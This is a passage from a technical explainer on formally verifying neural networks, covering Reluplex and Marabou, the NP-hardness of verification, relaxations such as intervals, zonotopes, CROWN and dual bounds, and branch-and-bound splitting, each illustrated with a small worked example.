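| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer | not reported |

All the networks have the same number of ReLUs, so the differences in solving time come largely from the input regions. The head-on property, whose region is a small box, took about 11 minutes per network. The property with no answer covers every direction, every heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet.

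Their robustness tests show the same effect on a single network. For one of five arbitrarily chosen inputs, proving robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, about 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1. A larger region leaves more neurons unstable, so the solver has to split the problem into more cases.

The tests in the fifth row of the table required about 1.5 million splits, which is a lot of computation but a tiny fraction of 2^300. For each property, the deepest chain of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested, was at most 69.

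### Marabou, Sherlock and running times since

In 2019 Katz, Barrett and a larger group presented Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. It keeps the cycle of simplex steps, repairs and late splits, but accepts any piecewise-linear activation function, including the maximum of several neurons. It can also divide the input region into pieces and solve them on separate processors, dividing a piece again if it takes too long.

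Another tool, Sherlock, computes the range of a network's output by alternating a fast local search with a mixed-integer program. Dutta, Jha and colleagues published the method in 2018 in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*. The search follows the slope of the output uphill until it stops making progress. The mixed-integer solver then looks for any input whose output is higher by at least a small tolerance. If it finds one, the local search resumes from there. Otherwise, the maximum is known to within the tolerance.

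In the running example, an uphill search from (−0.5, 0) gets stuck because y is flat there. The mixed-integer solver looks for a point with y ≥ 0.01 and might return (0.3, 0.1), from which the search climbs to y = 2 at the edge of the square. The solver then finds that no point has y ≥ 2.01, so the maximum lies between 2 and 2.01. Most of the improvement comes from the uphill steps, which take little computation. The exact solver is needed only to restart a stalled search or to prove that the search is finished.

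Verifiers have become much faster on these networks. Across all ten properties, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 combinations of a network and a property. Those 166 took about ten days, an average of nearly an hour and a half each. ACAS Xu was still a benchmark in the 2026 competition, where, according to Ladner and colleagues, the rules limit the total time for any benchmark to six hours. That would allow about two minutes for each of the 171 combinations. The hardware is different, so these figures are only a rough measure of progress in the algorithms.

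### Hiding a logic puzzle in a network

Improvements of this kind are unlikely to produce a verifier that is fast on every network, because even a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that its solutions are quick to check and that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the time grows at most like a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for 3-SAT exists.

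To turn a puzzle into a network, give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If p, q and r are the values of the three terms in a clause, with 1 − x standing for the negation of x, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r).

This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.

The inputs can also be fractions, however, which can make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable. Three variables give eight different clauses, depending on which variables are negated. No assignment satisfies all eight, since every assignment makes one of them false. But if each input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause expression equals 1.

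A second expression excludes fractions. For an input x, the network computes

x − ReLU(2x − 1).

Up to x = 0.5, the ReLU is inactive and the expression equals x, which is zero only at 0. Above 0.5, it equals x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is zero only at 1. The expression is positive between 0 and 1.

The network's output is the sum of the clause expressions minus the penalties. With m clauses, the output cannot exceed m, and it reaches m only if every input is 0 or 1 (so that every penalty is zero) and every clause is true. A verifier checking whether the output stays below m will therefore find a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network needs one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable (one of which just passes the input on), so a puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with a single hidden layer of 600 ReLUs. A verifier that was fast on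 all networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

This shows that finding a counterexample is at least as hard as 3-SAT. For the problem to be NP-complete, it must also be quick to check that a counterexample exists, given the right information. Katz and colleagues argued that the counterexample itself is enough, because one can run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange noticed that this argument doesn't limit how many digits the counterexample might need. They repaired it by supplying a list of which ReLUs are active instead. Given that list, the network is linear, and a linear program either finds a counterexample with a reasonable number of digits or shows that none exists for that list.

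They also found an error in the other half of the 2017 proof. The original expression for excluding fractions was max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), which the proof required to lie between 0 and a small number ε. Every x from 0 to 1 meets that requirement, so the expression excludes no fractions. Their corrected expression is the one above with the sign reversed. The theorem is true, but its published proof did not work.

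### What worst-case hardness implies

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every complete verifier is slow on some networks. Incomplete methods, which settle for approximate answers, are limited too. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard even to approximate a network's highest output within any fixed factor. The linear program in the running example gave 3 when the true maximum was 2, an overestimate by a factor of 1.5. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee an estimate within 1.5 times the maximum, or even a thousand times, on every network.

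Checking a proof that a property holds will also remain harder than checking a counterexample. Computer scientists do not expect every property that holds to have a short proof, so the record of a verifier's reasoning may be enormous.

The theorem's proof uses networks constructed to encode puzzles, which ordinary training does not aim to produce, so it does not establish that trained networks are hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange show that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If their number stays below a fixed limit, the problem is solvable in polynomial time however many inputs and purely linear neurons the network has. In practice, the difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons, because the others behave linearly within the region. A network with a million ReLUs of which 20 are unstable has about a million cases to check, fewer than the number of splits that Reluplex made for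 one ACAS Xu property. On a larger region, more of the same network's neurons may be unstable, which may make verification infeasible.

The theorem also does not explain every failure in practice. When Reluplex ran out of time on an ACAS Xu network, the problem itself may have been hard or the splits may have been poorly chosen, and we cannot tell which from NP-completeness. The later speed-up on the same networks suggests that much of the early difficulty came from the method.

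### Small networks can be hard too

Sälzer and Lange show, with the construction above, that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also prove that it remains NP-hard when every weight and bias comes from a set of only three numbers: a negative number, zero and a positive number. Storing weights at very low precision therefore does not remove the worst case.

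*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is hard for any set of inputs that contains a region of full dimension, however small. The difficulty therefore does not depend on the convenient specifications used in the proofs above, such as inputs between exactly 0 and 1.

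A network with few inputs can still have too many linear pieces to enumerate. This matters for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and for the benchmarks in which a generator draws pictures from a short list of numbers. A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons each has at most on the order of n^(k·d) linear pieces. The running example, with two inputs and one hidden layer of two neurons, has 2^2 = 4. For ACAS Xu, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51, which is far below 2^300 but still too many to enumerate.

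Froese, Grillo and colleagues prove that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a standard assumption that 3-SAT requires exponential time), no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent of n, even for one hidden layer. This rules out running times such as 2^d multiplied by n^3. In the worst case, going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method. The same holds for computing a Lipschitz constant exactly, so global bounds on a network's slope do not avoid the difficulty in general.

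Depth can make verification hard even for a network with a single input. Two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length, so the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as the input increases. Each further such layer doubles the number of linear pieces, so 30 layers, with 60 ReLUs, produce about a billion. Froese, Grillo and colleagues prove that verification with one input is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

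### Transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes a sequence of words or other tokens. Its attention mechanism lets the calculation at each position use information from all the others. Sequences can have any length, which creates a new difficulty for verification because there are infinitely many lengths to consider as well as infinitely many inputs.

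In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given encoder, which reads a sequence and accepts or rejects it, accepts at least one sequence. This question is undecidable for an idealized class of encoders that use exact arithmetic and attend only to the highest-scoring positions, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every encoder in the class. It remains undecidable when the precision grows only slowly with the length of the sequence.

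Two restrictions make the problem decidable. The first limits the sequence to a stated length, so an algorithm can in principle try every possibility. The problem is then NP-complete if its size is taken to grow with that length. The second restricts the encoder to computing with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. The problem is then at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME. For the hardest problems in that class, even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time.

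Comparing two transformers is even harder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that deciding whether two encoders agree on every input is EXPSPACE-complete when each position attends to exactly one other, so an algorithm may need memory exponential in the encoders' size. It also cites a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for softmax attention, the form used in practice, when the precision is finite but has no fixed limit. It reports that verification tools still largely cannot handle transformers.

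These theorems do not rule out useful proofs about transformers. Sälzer and colleagues note that their theorems still allow incomplete methods. Also, a robustness property usually concerns one input of known length. A transformer that classifies images cuts each picture into a fixed number of patches, so the undecidability results do not apply to it. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of such networks.

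## Bounding a network's output with relaxations

A verifier can often avoid most of an exact solver's case splitting by replacing the network with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every input-output pair the network can produce and possibly others. If none of the allowed pairs violates the property, the property holds for the network. In the running example, the mixed-integer search began with such a relaxation, a linear program with a maximum of 3. A tighter relaxation lets a verifier prove more properties but usually takes longer to compute, and incomplete verifiers differ largely in how they make this trade-off.

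### Intervals

Interval propagation computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, one layer at a time. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it takes the highest value of each term with a positive weight and the lowest value of each term with a negative weight. The ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

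In the running example, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, so z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2. Each hidden neuron therefore outputs between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4.

For y to equal 4, both neurons would have to output 2 at once. But h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and h2 only at (1, −1). The intervals bound each neuron separately, so they don't capture the fact that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

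This loss occurs even in a network without ReLUs. Suppose one layer computes p + q and p − q, and the next takes half the sum and half the difference of those two numbers. Together the two layers return p and q unchanged. But if p and q lie between −1 and 1, the intervals after the two layers run from −2 to 2. Ten such pairs of layers still return p and q, but the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

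### Zonotopes

Zonotopes avoid this problem by recording how values depend on each other. Each value is a centre plus multiples of symbols e1, e2 and so on, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Liu and colleagues define the resulting shape as the image of a cube under a linear map plus a shift, so it is symmetric about its centre.

With x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, the sums in the running example are z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. The pair (z1, z2) stays inside a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which has half the area of the square that the intervals allow. Linear layers cause no loss of precision. In the twenty-layer example, the symbols cancel and give the exact ranges of p and q.

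ReLUs do cause a loss, because a zonotope that passes through a ReLU acquires a bend and stops being a zonotope. The verifier therefore encloses the graph of each unstable ReLU in a slanted band and adds a new symbol for the position within the band. If z lies between l and u, the band has slope u/(u − l). Here the slope is 0.5, and the band runs from h = 0.5z to h = 0.5z + 1:

- h1 = 0.5·z1 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3
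- h2 = 0.5·z2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

Adding these gives y = e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, so y lies between −1 and 3. Compared with the interval bounds of 0 and 4, the upper limit is tighter but the lower limit is looser, because the bottom edge of the band passes below zero even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

AI2 used zonotopes with a looser treatment of the ReLU (Salman, Yang and colleagues, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, 2019). A later tool, DeepZ, introduced the tighter band and performed much better.

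### The triangle

The tightest set of linear constraints for a single unstable ReLU, taken by itself, is a triangle:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Rüdiger Ehlers proposed this relaxation for verification in 2017. The mixed-integer encoding reduces to the same relaxation when the variable a can take fractional values. With l = −2 and u = 2, that encoding requires h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2(1 − a). Adding the two gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ 0.5z + 1, which is the upper line of the triangle.

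For the running example, the two upper lines give

y = h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

If the square around (0, 0) shrinks to radius r, all these limits shrink in proportion, so we can calculate the largest radius at which each method proves that the prediction stays A. The true largest radius, 1.25, assumes that inputs may leave the original square.

| Method | Range of y at radius 1 | Proves robustness at any radius below |
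|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | 0.625 |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | 0.83 |
| Triangle | 0 to 3 | 0.83 |
| True values | 0 to 2 | 1.25 |

At radius 1, none of the three methods proves or refutes the claim that y stays below 2.5. For example, the triangle relaxation reaches 3 at (1, 0), where the real network gives only 2. When its bound doesn't prove a property, an incomplete verifier should therefore return "unknown" unless it has found an actual input that violates the property.

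### Working backwards from the output

The triangle needs finite limits l and u for every neuron, and good limits require further calculations. To get the best ones, a verifier would solve two linear programs for every neuron, and large networks have millions of neurons. CROWN (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) need no linear-programming solver. They keep the triangle's upper line but replace its two lower sides with a single line,

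h ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1.

Any such line lies on or below the ReLU's graph. The verifier can then compute an upper bound on the output by backward substitution:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Replace each z with its formula in terms of the preceding layer, and collect the terms.
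4. Repeat until only the inputs remain.

The result is a linear function of the inputs that is at least as large as the network's output everywhere in the region. Its maximum over an L∞ ball of radius ε is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In the running example, the function is x1 + 2, with value 2 at the centre and coefficients 1 and 0, so the bound is 2 + 1 = 3. The function also proves the property on the three quarters of the square where x1 is below 0.5, because x1 + 2 is below 2.5 there.

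The method loses no precision in linear layers because terms cancel during the substitution. However, each layer needs bounds for all the layers before it, and Salman and colleagues give a running time that grows with the square of the number of layers.

The slope α has no effect on the upper bound for y, because both neurons have positive weights. It matters for the difference h1 − h2, whose true maximum is 2. The substitution gives

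h1 − h2 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 − α·z2 = (0.5 − α)·x1 + (0.5 + α)·x2 + 1.

With α = 1, the highest value of the right-hand side is 3. With any α from 0 to 0.5, it is exactly 2.

Methods that use the zonotope band fix α at u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. CROWN and DeepPoly choose α for each neuron to keep the lower line close to the ReLU. The area between the line and the ReLU is α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2, which is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and at α = 0 if u is smaller. In the running example u equals −l, so the area is the same for every α, and this rule gives no reason to choose the slope that gives the exact answer over the one that gives 3. The best slope depends on the quantity the verifier is bounding as well as on the neuron.

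A later method, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient steps. In the example, the bound is 1 + 2α, so lowering α from 1 improves it until it reaches 2 at α = 0.5. Every α along the way gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop whenever the bound is good enough. Ladner and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN runs this optimization on graphics processors and adjusts the bounds of the intermediate and final layers together. The tool's library also covers tanh, max pooling and the operations in transformers, using other pairs of lines.

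### Dual bounds

On the second day of the 2019 symposium, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham gave the invited talk, which AAAI lists as "Verification of neural networks: Tightness, Scalability and Broad Applicability". *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) derives bounds from Lagrangian duality, a standard technique in optimization. The method replaces the equations that connect the layers with penalties for violating them.

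In the running example, the verifier wants the maximum of ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Suppose z1 and z2 may instead take any values between −2 and 2, whatever the inputs are, but the verifier subtracts

p·(z1 − x1 − x2) + p·(z2 − x1 + x2)

from the total, where p is a fixed price. In the real network both brackets are zero and nothing changes. The new maximum therefore cannot be lower than the true one, whatever p is. Rearranging the terms gives three parts that have no variables in common:

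[ReLU(z1) − p·z1] + [ReLU(z2) − p·z2] + 2p·x1.

The verifier can maximize each part separately. For p between 0 and 1, the maximum of each bracket is the larger of 2 − 2p and 2p, and the maximum of the last part is 2p. The resulting bounds on y are:

| Price p | Bound on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 |

A Lagrange multiplier of zero gives the interval bound, and the best multiplier, 0.5, gives the same bound as the triangle. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the best multipliers always give the same bound as Ehlers's linear program with the same limits l and u. A full method allows a different multiplier for every equation. Finding the best ones is an unconstrained convex problem, which simple gradient-type methods can solve. As with α-CROWN, the search can stop at any point with a valid bound.

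The main advantage of this approach was that it handled more kinds of activation functions and input regions than earlier ones. Each neuron contributes a maximization over one variable, which is easy for nearly any activation function, whereas most verifiers at the time relied on the function being piecewise linear. The input region can also be discrete or combinatorial, for instance all images in which at most k pixels change, each by at most ε. Dvijotham and colleagues reported the best verified error bounds of the time on the standard image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) improved on their method by splitting the problem into parts differently.

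Dual methods are closely related to backward substitution. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (2018) computed reasonable values for the dual variables in a single backward pass through the network, instead of searching for the best ones. Salman and colleagues show that this pass is the same calculation as CROWN's when the lower lines have suitable slopes.

### Why errors grow with depth

An error in one layer can cause another in the next. If the running example gains a second hidden layer with one neuron, h3 = ReLU(y − 2), that neuron is always inactive and outputs zero, because y never exceeds 2. But the triangle relaxation only shows that y is at most 3, so the neuron's input appears to range from −2 to 1. The verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable and relax it with another triangle, which allows h3 to be as high as 1. Intervals allow it to be as high as 2. If the next layer multiplies h3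 by a weight of 10, the error grows tenfold.

Salman and colleagues identify three sources of looseness. Each unstable neuron adds error. The relaxations of later layers use limits from earlier ones, so errors accumulate, and the researchers expect this to be a problem in very deep and recurrent networks. Finally, the limits l and u describe each neuron separately, so they allow combinations of values that the layer never produces.

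### The single-neuron limit

The methods so far all relax each ReLU separately. Salman and colleagues put them into one framework and prove that none of them can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation with the best limits it can compute on each ReLU's input. Solving the dual problem doesn't help, because the best dual bound equals the best bound from the triangle. They also prove this for sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, replacing the triangle with the tightest convex shape around each function.

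To find out how much this limit matters in practice, they computed the best single-neuron bound exactly by solving linear programs for all the neurons. This took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows some of their results, as percentages of the test images, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST. An attack gives a lower limit on the share of images for which the network is wrong or not robust, and each verifier gives an upper limit. The exact solver, which used mixed-integer programming with a time limit of one hour, gives both.

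| Training | L∞ radius | Attack: at least | Exact solver | Best single-neuron bound: at most | Fast dual bound: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20 | 20 to 49 | 66 | 76 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16 | 16 to 34 | 62 | 71 |
| To suit the fast dual bound | 0.1 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 18 |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the exact solver proved robustness for about 66 per cent of the images, and the best single-neuron bound for about 38 per cent. So for at least 27 per cent of the images, the network is robust but no single-neuron bound can prove it. Computing the best bound instead of the fast one closed only a small part of the gap. The gap nearly disappears when the network has been trained to suit the relaxation. Salman and colleagues note that even loose interval bounds can work well in training.

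They also compared radii on ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the relaxations could prove. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. The attack can miss closer adversarial examples, which may explain part of the gap. In the running example, where the true radius is known, the triangle alone accounts for a factor of 1.5.

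### Constraints on several neurons at once

The bound of 3 in the running example comes from points such as (1, 0), where each neuron's triangle relaxation separately allows an output of 1.5. Adding one joint constraint, h1 + h2 ≤ 2, lowers the bound to 2, the true maximum.

A verifier can derive this constraint from the diamond that contains (z1, z2). The sum ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) is convex, so its maximum over the diamond occurs at a corner. Its values at the four corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the maximum is 2. Over the larger square defined by the separate limits on z1 and z2, the maximum would be 4, at the corner (2, 2). The joint constraint is tight because it uses the relation between z1 and z2, which the triangles do not use. In this small network the constraint is also the bound we are trying to prove, but in a deeper network it would tighten the bounds on a hidden layer and therefore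 on the layers after it.

Singh and colleagues introduced the first general method of this kind, k-ReLU, in 2019. It computes linear constraints jointly on the inputs and outputs of groups of up to k unstable neurons. Semidefinite programming can also capture interactions, by writing the ReLU as a quadratic condition, h·(h − z) = 0 with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and relaxing that. Neither the semidefinite relaxation nor the triangle is always tighter, and standard semidefinite solvers cannot handle large networks. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues address this size limit in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, using a dual method for the semidefinite relaxation.

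The amount of computation required is the main obstacle for joint constraints too. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each group needs several constraints. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore apply joint constraints to only two or three neurons. They estimate how much each unstable neuron loosens the output bounds, select the layer with the highest total, and take its highest-scoring neurons. Two neurons require 4 constraints for each choice of bounding lines, three require 20, and four would require 72.

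For two neurons with the triangles of the running example, one of these constraints has the form

h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5·(z1 + z2) + d,

and the task is to find a small d for which it always holds. The separate triangles give d = 2. The method of Shmuel and Katz tightens d by considering every combination of active and inactive for the selected neurons and keeping the weakest result. In the running example, all four combinations give d = 1. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, it follows that y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact.

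They built this into Marabou and tested it on 344 local robustness problems for fully connected MNIST networks, with a time limit of just under four hours. They used the new constraints only for the first round of bounding and DeepPoly for the rest. The table shows how many problems each version settled.

| Networks | Problems | DeepPoly only | Joint constraints on a few neurons | Joint constraints on nearly all neurons |
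|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 272 | 174 | 245 | 40 |
| Other activation functions | 72 | 28 | 56 | 54 |
| All | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The largest improvement was on a network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, where the number of settled problems rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On easy problems, DeepPoly alone was faster. The full version, which puts joint constraints on nearly all neurons, usually ran out of time. But on a network that includes multiplication and softmax, it settled all 36 problems in nearly two hours each, while the partial version settled 29 in about a minute each. Shmuel and Katz wrote the full version themselves as a stand-in for existing multi-neuron tools, so its times may not be representative of theirs.

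Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN also considers neurons together, by adding cutting planes. These are linear constraints that the real network always satisfies but that exclude some of the extra points in a relaxation, as h1 + h2 ≤ 2 does in the running example.

### What joint constraints cannot do

Joint constraints succeed on small examples, but no method that handles one layer at a time can give an exact relaxation for every network, even if it computes the best possible constraints on all the neurons in each layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*.

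Their example has the same input square as ours. The first hidden layer computes

- u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

and later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which a few more ReLUs can do. The lowest output is 1. At the input (−1, −1), the first layer outputs (2, 0), and at (−1, 1) it outputs (0, 2). The network never produces the midpoint, (1, 1), but any linear constraint that holds at two points also holds halfway between them. The relaxation must therefore admit (1, 1), where the later layers would output 0. Its lower bound can't exceed 0, although the true minimum is 1, and multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as one likes.

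A constraint that spans several layers can exclude the midpoint. But one can insert layers that pass their values on unchanged until the two halves of the network are too far apart for any single constraint to cover both. Mao and colleagues prove that no method whose constraints span a fixed fraction of the layers, short of all of them, is exact for every network. This result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks and, unlike the hardness theorems, does not depend on running time or on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Constraints that span all the layers can be exact, but finding the best ones amounts to solving the original problem.

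Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how well a relaxation bounds them, so researchers have also studied which functions have at least one network with exact bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) gives results for several methods. For functions of one input, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can be exact for every convex piecewise-linear function, which is not true of intervals. Multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for every continuous piecewise-linear function of one input, convex or not, with a single-layer network.

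With two inputs, the triangle relaxation already fails to bound the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 exactly, whichever ReLU network computes it. For the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), it gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. k-ReLU also gives 1.5, because it groups only unstable neurons and this network has only one. Mao and colleagues obtain the exact bound by including the stable neuron that carries x2 in the group. Since x1 is at most 1, ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2, and adding x2 gives an upper bound of 1.

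Mao and colleagues also prove that every continuous piecewise-linear function, with any number of inputs, can be computed by some network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so it can't be used for verification, because those values must be known before the network is built. But it does show that the imprecision comes from how a network computes its function, and they suggest training networks to suit multi-neuron relaxations.

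For a network that is already trained, the remaining option is to divide the problem into pieces on which the relaxation is exact. Mao and colleagues prove that in the worst case the best layer-by-layer relaxation never requires more pieces than a single-neuron one, and they construct a network for which it requires exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. However, each layer-by-layer bound takes far longer to compute. In Shmuel and Katz's experiments, the extra time usually outweighed the benefit when joint constraints covered nearly all the neurons.

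## Combining bounds with case splitting

A relaxation that is too loose for a whole region is often tight enough for each half of it. Branch and bound therefore divides a verification problem into cases, bounds each case separately, and splits further only where the bound fails. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, treat today's leading complete verifiers as versions of this method, including SMT-based ones such as Marabou. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, and proceeds as follows:

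1. Take a subproblem from the list and bound the output with a relaxation.
2. If the bound proves the property for this subproblem, discard it.
3. Otherwise, search for a counterexample, for instance by running the network on the input where the relaxation is at its worst. If that input violates the property, stop, because the property is false.
4. If the search finds nothing, split the subproblem into smaller ones that together cover it, and add them to the list.
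5. Repeat until the list is empty, which proves the property, or until time runs out, in which case the answer is "unknown".

In the running example, the relaxation bounds y by x1 + 2, which reaches 3 at (1, 0). The real y there is only 2, so the point is not a counterexample to the claim that y stays below 2.5. (With A's score at 1.5 it would be one, and the search would end without any splitting.) The verifier therefore splits on the first neuron, and later on the second:

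| Case | Upper bound on y | Highest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 | split |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 | 2 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |

When x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first neuron is exact, but the bound does not improve. At (1, 1) the input of the second neuron is 0, and its triangle relaxation still allows an output of 1. Splitting that neuron removes the error. The three proved cases cover the square, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. The mixed-integer search described earlier followed the same tree but solved a linear program at each of the five steps, while each step here is one backward substitution.

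### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the range of an input. If it halves the range of x1 at 0 and then halves the right-hand part at 0.5, it proves the property in three pieces, with bounds of 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. Each split narrows the limits on both neurons, which tightens both triangles. The choice of input matters, because halving x2 first gives a bound of 2.67 on both halves and doesn't prove the property on either.

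Splitting on neurons makes the method complete for ReLU networks, for the same reason that Reluplex's search must end. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, only linear programs remain, and solving each one either proves the property for that case or gives a real counterexample.

Input splitting only approaches the exact answer. For example, it could never prove that y is at most 2, although this is true. Any box that contains the corner (1, 1) also contains points on both sides of the line x1 = x2, so the second neuron stays unstable and the bound stays slightly above 2, however small the box is. The neuron splits in the table give a bound of exactly 2, which proves the property.

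The choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons often depends on the number of inputs. Halving every input once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, and works with any activation function. For images, verifiers split neurons, because fixing a few influential ones may be enough. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both together.

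In 2019, Weiming Xiang, Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson presented an early form of input splitting, which they called specification-guided. Their method computes output ranges with interval arithmetic and bisects a box only if its output range overlaps the forbidden outputs. In the running example, intervals give y ≤ 2 on the half where x1 ≤ 0, which settles that half, so the method would split only the other half, where the interval bound is 4. A method that divides the square evenly would needlessly split the settled half too.

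Specifications such as L0 robustness, where an attacker may change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image, call for a different kind of split. The verifier of Deng and colleagues splits the choice of pixels. If four pixels may change, one subproblem might require at least two of them to lie in the set {1, 3, 7, 8}. If the bound doesn't prove robustness for that subproblem, the verifier replaces the set with {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, which together contain every pair from the original set. It passes any subproblem that it can neither prove nor split to a mixed-integer solver.

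### Split constraints as multipliers

Branch and bound needs a fast bounding method because it may have to bound millions of subproblems. Backward substitution is fast but makes poor use of splits. It can replace a split ReLU with a linear function, but it still maximizes over the whole input region, including inputs that the split has excluded. Linear-programming solvers enforce the split constraints exactly but are much slower. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to include these constraints in backward substitution.

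Suppose that in the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 of some network, backward substitution arrives at the upper bound x1 + 2·x2. Over the square this reaches 3 at (1, 1), a point that does not belong to the case. β-CROWN adds the term −β·(x1 + x2), where the multiplier β is at least zero. Within the case this term is never negative, so the result is still a valid upper bound there:

x1 + 2·x2 − β·(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)·x1 + (2 − β)·x2.

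The maximum over the whole square is 3 for β = 0, 2 for β = 0.5 and 1 for β = 1, which is the true maximum within the case, reached at (−1, 1). The multiplier β plays the same role as the dual variables in the dual method. In a deep network, the verifier adds one such term at each split neuron as it works backwards, then improves all the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps. The verifier can stop early because any β of zero or more gives a valid bound.

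The running example does not need multipliers. Each bound in the table above reaches its highest value at a point within its case, so enforcing the split would not change the bound.

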